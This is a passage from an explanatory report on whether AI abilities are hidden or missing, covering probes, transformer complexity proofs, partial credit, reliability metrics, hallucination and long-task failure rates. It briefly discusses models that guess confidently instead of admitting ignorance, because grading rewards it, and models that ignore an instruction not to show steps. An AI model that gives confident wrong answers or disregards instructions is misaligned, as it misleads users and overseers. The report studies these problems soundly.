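The gain on school mathematics is harder to attribute to luck, because the answers can be any number. On these problems, the altered models wrote out a short calculation although they were instructed not to show steps. The change seems to have freed them from that instruction, which a different prompt would have done more easily.

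### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model's weights can contain information that the model can't retrieve. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li demonstrated this in 2023 in a series of experiments, *Physics of Language Models*. They pretrained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half.

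A model that had seen only one biography of each person could reproduce the text but failed nearly all the questions about people it had not been asked about in training. A model that had seen several versions, with different wording and sentence order, answered nearly all of these questions. After this varied pretraining, probes could read a person's details from the hidden state at the name. With one version each, most details became readable only just before they appeared in the text. The model had stored the biography as a sequence of words, and the name alone was not enough to retrieve the facts.

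The model's failure falls between "hidden" and "missing". The fact is in the weights, but fine-tuning on data about tens of thousands of other people was not enough to teach the model to answer questions about it. A prompt that got the model to recite the biography first might still work, since the fact would then be in its context window. A forecaster who hears that a model "has" some knowledge should ask in what form the researchers found it. A model's ability to complete a passage from a medical textbook is weak evidence that it can apply the passage to a patient.

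Later researchers have looked for the same gap in ordinary models. Choo and colleagues cite *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, as showing that facts in a model's intermediate hidden states often don't appear in what it writes.

A model can also leave something out of its writing because it has no reason to include it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) collected 300 short stories and pieces of practical advice from three commercial models, and none contained a problem solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or the like. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 trials.

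The study examined only the models' behaviour, not their internals, and one person judged the outputs, counting doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. Shigemura suggests that training for helpfulness suppresses these endings, but did not compare the models with versions that lacked such training. The models also had not failed at anything, because nobody had asked for a miracle. The result is mainly a caution that a model may be able to produce a behaviour on request even when that behaviour is absent from 300 outputs.

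### How far researchers trust these tools

Researchers who build tools for looking inside models are careful about what they promise. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a network produces its behaviour. That proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to support its production monitors, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes.

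A monitor is useful even if it only raises an alarm that people can investigate. A probe that finds nothing is a much weaker basis for concluding that an ability is missing. The probe may have looked at the wrong layer, or the model may store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a positive result that survives the controls is stronger evidence than a negative one.

### What proofs can rule out

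A proof can settle some questions that experiments cannot, because it covers every possible prompt and every possible setting of the weights. The most relevant proofs concern how many steps of calculation a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can do one after another.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, each token can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, so the model can do many things in parallel. But if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the model has to do the steps in order, using later layers for later steps. Suppose a model with 80 layers works out a formula with nested brackets from the innermost pair outwards, and needs two layers for each level. If it has to answer immediately, it can handle at most 40 levels. If it can write down the value of each level, that value becomes part of its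 input, and all 80 layers are available again for the next level.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems behind this picture, which compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems these circuits can solve when the number of gates may grow moderately with the length of the input but the longest path through the circuit must stay below a fixed limit. The gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, and can check whether most of their inputs are 1.

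To show that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, mathematicians replace each operation inside a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole stack of circuits has a fixed depth too. (The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly as the input gets longer.)

How much writing is allowed makes a large difference:

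- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, say from 10 steps for 1,000 tokens to 20 for a million, the model still cannot solve anything outside TC⁰.
- If it grows as a polynomial, such as the square of the length, a transformer with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- If it is unlimited, even a transformer with the standard form of attention can imitate any computer.

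*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) refines this by proving that raising the number of allowed steps to a power even slightly above 1, for example from n² to n²·², lets transformers solve strictly more problems. Even a generous limit on the length of a model's reasoning can therefore prevent it from solving some problems.

These results mean that if a problem lies outside TC⁰ and a model has to answer without intermediate steps, neither prompting nor fine-tuning will make it solve the problem at every length, because no setting of the weights would work. Critics who blame the model's training for this failure are mistaking a limit of the test conditions for a flaw in training. Allowing intermediate steps can make a large difference in practice. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 0.4% of the multi-step arithmetic problems when it had to answer directly and 66%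 when it could write out its steps.

But the theorems leave a lot open for anyone judging a particular model:

- **Assumptions.** Transformers that can write steps are provably more powerful than those that cannot. But the proof that particular problems are out of reach often depends on an assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) uses one to show that evaluating tree-shaped expressions, such as nested formulas, is beyond a transformer without steps. Complexity theorists generally accept it, but nobody has proved it.
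- **Length.** The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. At any fixed length, a large enough network could solve the problem, if only by storing all the answers. Real inputs are finite, and the point at which a model starts to fail can move a long way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.
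- **Typical cases.** A problem is outside the class if some inputs defeat the transformer at unlimited lengths. The model may still get most everyday inputs right, because few real formulas have 41 levels of brackets.
- **Learning.** A proof that written steps are enough shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* describes a theorem by Kraus and colleagues on this point. Under certain assumptions about how models learn, a transformer that learns to write steps on short examples can carry the method over to all longer ones only if the problem was in TC⁰ in the first place.

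Proofs are also of little help once a model can write out intermediate steps. The models that failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks could write thousands of tokens, so theorems about answering without intermediate steps don't explain their failure.

### Partial credit

Benchmarks usually count an answer as right or wrong, which hides progress in between. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises from 50% to 80%, this probability goes from 0.1% to about 11%, and at 95% it is about 60%. Someone who sees only the final scores may think an ability appeared suddenly, although per-token accuracy improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where apparent jumps in the arithmetic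 of GPT-3 models became smooth curves when they gave credit for nearly correct answers.

For open models, a judge can also read off the probability of the right answer without sampling hundreds of answers. If the answer is a three-digit number, blind guessing gives each possibility a probability of 0.1%. A model that gives the right one 2% is doing 20 times better than chance, even though it will seem unable to do the task if it always outputs its most probable answer. This method works best when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the probability depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the judge has to average over many attempts.

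Partial credit misleads when part of the answer is easy for reasons unrelated to the ability. Multiplying 4,738 by 6,291 gives 29,806,758. Rounding the two numbers gives the first two digits, and the last digit follows from 8 × 1. A program that uses these shortcuts and guesses the other five digits will get about 3.5 of the eight digits right on average, or 44%, without being able to carry. As models improve, they may pick up more such shortcuts, and the rising score will look like progress towards multiplication.

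An average over steps can also hide a step that the model cannot do. If a model does each of ten steps correctly 85.5% of the time, it completes the task about 21% of the time. If a second model does each of nine steps correctly 95% of the time and always fails the tenth, its average is also 85.5%, but it never completes the task. More attempts would help only the first model. It is therefore better to report each step's success rate separately.

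Memorised solutions can raise partial credit too, so the judge again needs new problems. To catch shortcuts, the judge can compare the probability of the right answer with that of a near miss, such as 29,816,758 in the multiplication above. If a model gives the right answer a higher probability than many such near misses, it is probably doing some of the carrying. If the right answer and the near misses all get about the same probability, and this stays true across model generations, the partial credit comes from something other than carrying.

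A judge who has several of these signs should weigh them by how they tend to go wrong:

| Sign | Verdict it favours | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the information and beats its controls | Hidden, though weakly | The probe learned the task from its labels, or the model never uses the information |
| A probe finds nothing | Missing, very weakly | The information is in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read |
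| Changing the hidden states produces the right answer | Hidden, if the change was made without the answer | The researchers used the answer key to choose the change |
| The model recites a fact but cannot answer questions about it | Stored fact, missing ability to use it | A prompt that makes the model recite the fact first may be enough |
| The behaviour never appears unless someone asks for it | Hidden | The model had no reason to produce it, so there was no failure to explain |
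| A proof shows that the problem is out of reach without written steps | Missing while steps are forbidden, undecided once they are allowed | Real inputs are too short or too easy for the limit to matter |
| Partial credit or the probability of the right answer is rising | Partly present and improving | Shortcuts, memorised answers, or one step that the model always fails |
| Neither rises above what guessing and shortcuts would give | Missing | The answer format or a faulty prompt prevents the model from attempting the task |

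## Unreliability: mistakes on tasks the model can do

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task, and not by luck, has the ability to do it. The remaining dispute is over why it doesn't succeed every time and whether that could be fixed with little effort.

### Success on every attempt

An average score says little about whether anyone can depend on a model. The usual measure of that is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

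pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row if its attempts are independent. pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where someone can pick out the good answer. pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits work where every attempt counts, such as issuing refunds.

A benchmark's pass^k is the average of the pass^k for each task, so it depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents can both average 60% and have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^8 under 2%. GPT-4o was between these extremes in 2024. It averaged 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

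Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking. Each model tried every task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database. A run passed only if the agent made exactly the required changes and no others. These are the results for five of the models, with the number of tasks in the middle columns:

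| Model | Average score | Solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved | Share of failures on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, have almost the same average, but Astra solved 231 tasks every time and Kimi only 68. An employer could therefore leave far more of the work to Astra unsupervised. Kimi solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. Few of these successes are likely to be luck, because most tasks need several correct changes to a database. So most of Kimi's failures were on tasks it can do, while most of Astra's were on tasks it never solved in this set-up.

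### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Sceptics often cite a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Its idea of reliability comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it uses twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
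- Robustness covers whether its score holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Rabanser and colleagues designed these measures to be independent of accuracy. For example, if an agent solves a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

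They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. The other was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The agents did every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed at random.

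Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only a little overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents usually recovered when a tool failed, but rewording an instruction could still cause them to make mistakes. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The design of the overall score explains some of this lack of progress. Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with failed tools and changed formats, so they had little room to improve on those measures. Agents also lose points for reaching the right result by a different route each time, which few customers would mind. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, although the harness can greatly affect a model's performance.

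Results from newer models also weaken the case for a plateau. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks on all 20 attempts and Claude Opus 5 solved 241, while the average score doubled. The number of tasks solved on every attempt nearly tripled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, although the average score fell by almost four points. Astra also failed more consistently, with 147 tasks it never solved compared with Sol's 67.

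Rabanser and colleagues reject the objection that reliability needs no separate study. They argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, and no current model reaches perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks. Astra and Kimi support this argument, because nobody could have told from their average scores which of the two to leave unsupervised.

### Random and systematic errors

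Whether repeated attempts help depends on whether a model's errors are random or systematic. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and its errors on each question are independent. If it answers five times and the user takes the majority answer, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Taking the majority answer from five independent attempts raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 84%. But if the model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority is wrong on those too, and accuracy stays at 70%. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 99% of the time, which raises its chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to 93%. This takes five times the computation, so random errors of this kind are a removable handicap for anyone willing to use that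 much.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong on yes-or-no questions. If the model is right 40% of the time, a majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time. Voting also works better for answers than for actions. An agent cannot issue a refund five times and then keep the most common result, so it would have to make its attempts on a copy of the database.

Systematic failures need a different remedy. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. Trying again would probably waste money, so a judge should try better prompts, a better harness or a little training instead.

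Knowing whether a model's errors are random or systematic is not enough to tell whether it has a hidden ability or lacks one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in all ten trials. This error was systematic, yet the related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. These errors varied because the model did not know the answer, and voting would only have chosen one of the wrong dates. Variation is therefore evidence of ability only if the right answer appears more often than it would by guessing.

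A judge who changes the prompt or harness should compare results task by task, because an average can hide, for example, that 40 tasks became reliable and 35 became unreliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with a paired statistical test based on whether the agent solves each task on every run.

### Longer reasoning and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme and several universities and institutes, measured how much of models' error is random. It splits the error into two parts:

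error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". Suppose 70% of the programs a model writes for a task pass a given test. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average squared error is 0.30. The bias is 0.3, so bias² is 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%. If none of the programs pass, the incoherence is zero, because all the error comes from bias.

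Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software fixes and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

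Models were more erratic on their unusually long attempts, which complicates Aschenbrenner's hope that longer thinking would unlock what models can already do. However, a model may write at length because it has lost its way. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and the random share of their errors fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors that were random fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Scaling up may therefore not remove random errors on hard tasks, but averaging over many attempts can. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. All these models date from 2025, so the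 exact shares may not hold for current models.

### Why models guess

Some mistakes happen because a model guesses when it should admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues trace this guessing to two stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts in the text follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will meet such a fact for the first time. The share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model has to supply will be new to it. A model that imitates confident text will give a plausible date for these.

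They prove that, with high probability, the error rate on facts without a pattern is at least

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of examples and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is about 19% minus δ. Pretraining pushes δ close to zero, so a base model can hardly avoid these errors, even if its training data contain no mistakes.

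The result does not apply to every model, because later training can make δ large, which removes the lower limit. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", since anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, which this one extends, involves no notion of truth. In that proof, a statement counts as a hallucination if it could not have come from the training documents, even if it is true.

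Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model to do well on them rewards guessing.

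One proposed remedy for guessing is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With t = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should say that it does not know. The question has to state the target because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are answering under different assumptions about how sure they need to be.

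### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalises guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which models answer 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without tools and with instructions to answer only if confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get fully right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. On the other half of those questions, it declined or gave a partial answer.

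The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All these models get the same instructions, and their rates vary too widely for one shared limit to explain.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% may not mean that it is worse, since Artificial Analysis removed easy questions in October. Differences in training are the most likely explanation for the spread, but the developers have not published enough about their training to prove that they rewarded caution differently.

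A low rate has a cost in correct answers. The firm also publishes a net score, S, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If S and the hallucination rate h are both written as fractions, the share of right answers is (S + h)/(1 + h). These are the approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
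| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 59 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 48 | 2 or 3 |

Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 46, the third-placed model's score. Carbon gives about 7 fewer right answers than Opus and 13 fewer wrong ones, which is a good exchange for most users. Argon gives at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and two or three fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might in medicine.

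A very low rate can also mean that a model knows little and declines to answer nearly every question. In an earlier edition of the table, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that when the benchmark began in 2025, a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36 on the net score.

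Carbon must be able to tell, at least roughly, which questions it can answer correctly, because refusing at random would not produce its result. If Opus withheld answers at random until it got only five in 100 questions wrong, it would have about 19 right answers left, not 59. For short factual questions, guessing looks largely like a removable handicap, since at least one leading model avoids most of it while losing only a modest number of right answers.

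### Telling good attempts from bad ones

Sceptics can accept all this and still argue, with good reason, that a model that cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones lacks a real ability, which extra attempts do not supply. A person who is right 70% of the time is useful if they know which 70%, because they can ask for help with the rest. In Li and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but that is of little use to a business that can't identify the successful run. The failures were also hard to spot, because across 12 models, 81% of the failed runs ended as if finished, after the agent had changed at least one record.

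In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They then assessed the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the ratings match the success rate overall, so that the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether successes get higher ratings than failures. A weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 70% of days, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

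Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to recognise which of their answers are wrong, improved on τ-bench, where the tasks are structured and the simulated customer reacts to mistakes. On GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

This is the best evidence that something is missing, but it comes from a single method, self-rating. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because ordinary users can do it, and left out separate judge models, trained predictors and internal signals. By the working definition, the ability is missing at a budget of one prompt, but calling it missing altogether would require those methods to fail as well. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals in a model's internal activity about whether its statements were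 accurate. Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience also show that a model can recognise many gaps in its own knowledge, although a recalled fact is easier to judge than a long piece of work.

A judge can test the reply by having the model choose the best of its own 20 attempts without seeing the answer key. On the office tasks, choosing at random would give Kimi-K3 its average score of 57%, and perfect choices would give it 94%. The closer the result is to 57%, the stronger the sceptics' case. If it were close to 94%, most of Kimi's unreliability would be a removable handicap, though removing it would take 20 attempts and a way to undo the failed ones.

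## Declining performance on long tasks

An early mistake on a long task may spoil everything the agent builds on it, so agents would do worse on long tasks even if they handled each step as well as they do on short ones. The sceptics need to claim that agents do even worse on long tasks than their errors on short ones would suggest.

### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is then

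pⁿ.

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent with 99.9% accuracy completes it 90% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point between these agents, despite the large difference in how often they complete the task.

Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the 99% agent notices and fixes half of its errors, only 0.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success rises to about 61%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, it does as well as the 99.9% agent.

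Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest task that an agent completes with a given success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

If a task requires every step to be correct and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on benchmarks of short questions while the length of tasks that models can complete is growing fast.

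The formula also fits the Tower of Hanoi results fairly well. An error rate of about 0.7% per move would produce DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on the 255 moves of eight disks, but only a 3% success rate on the 511 moves of nine disks, where the model's performance collapsed. Sinha and colleagues likewise interpret these failures as cases where the models knew the method and followed it correctly for many steps before making a mistake.

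The formula assumes that an agent is as accurate at step 90 as at step 1. If that were true, long tasks would need no special ability, and developers would only have to lower the error rate or add checks.

### Steady, rising and falling failure rates

An agent's error rate might instead climb as it works. If the rate rose evenly from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, the agent's chance of success would be 13%, compared with 37% at a steady 1%. If the agent's own growing history caused the rise, restarting it every 20 steps with an accurate handover note would keep the rate at or below 1.4% and raise its chance of success to about 30%. Restarts would not help an agent whose error rate is steady.

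METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI agents try the same tasks, so it can plot an agent's success rate against the time a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person explained METR's curves about as well as METR's own formula. An agent that failed at a constant rate would have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

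An agent that fails at a steady rate and has a one-hour half-life reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes, and 99% on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the steady rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting errors, or that the average combined people of different ability.

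Hamilton (2026) then fitted a formula that lets the failure rate change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, λ (lambda) sets the overall scale, and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The failure rate is steady if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. If people and agents all succeed on half of one-hour tasks, the formula gives success rates on eight-hour tasks of 22% at κ = 0.37, 9% at κ = 0.6 and 0.4% at κ = 1. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but κ did not move towards the human value.

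These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure rates probably fall during a task. He also pointed out that Hamilton's formula and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

None of this can be read reliably from a curve that compares different tasks, because the failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that agents succeed on half of the one-hour tasks because half of them are easy, with 90% success, and half are hard, with 10%. If each group has a steady failure rate, success at two hours is 81% on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones, an average of 41%. A steady rate across all tasks would have given 25%.

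Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of the usual form can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, and proposed using repeated runs instead. If the rate is steady, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs should both succeed more often, because the second starts fresh. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older set of runs, the evidence suggested that it rises.

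Zhao cautions that in the newer data, the evidence for a rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The calculation also assumes that long tasks are no more likely to be hard than short ones. Even if the rise is real, it could mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

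*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) varies the number of steps given to agents that make business decisions. It reports a failure rate that accelerates, with collapse in as few as sixteen steps when the agent directs itself.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which length was almost the only difficulty. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the procedure and the list, so the model did not have to plan or recall any facts.

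Nearly all the models added correctly on the first turn, but their accuracy then fell quickly. The best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have had an 86% chance. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell over time, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not cause the decline.

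To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. This separated two effects:

- With a history free of errors, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history did some harm by itself. Models with more than 200 billion weights barely suffered from this.
- With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and the largest models were not immune.

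Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation, which after a run of wrong answers is another wrong answer. They found the same effect in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA.

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of wrong ones. Alternatively, their accuracy may have held because the harness dropped their earlier reasoning, and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Removing the history also reduced the decline in models that did not reason first, while a prompt telling them to check their answers did not eliminate it.

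If a model recovers at turn 100 once the history is removed, it was able to do the step all along, because removing the history changes no weights and gives the model no help with addition. But the harness could delete the history safely only because the running total was all that mattered. On a real project, the agent needs to know why it made its earlier decisions, and a harness that removes the errors can also remove what the agent has learned.

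The remaining errors depend heavily on the model. Another test measured how many numbers each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Taking the majority answer from several attempts helped little. Test conditions alone therefore don't explain the gap between the models, and GPT-5's accuracy probably required training. All these models date from 2025. Sinha and colleagues say that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real projects.

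### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of length is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which it should succeed half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR estimated it for the 228 tasks in its set at the time:

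1. Software engineers attempted each task, usually about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had too few usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI agent tried the tasks several times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.
3. METR fitted a curve to each agent's results. If P is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

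The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero. With α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, it is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the same agent's 80% horizon is 13 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original METR paper, found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

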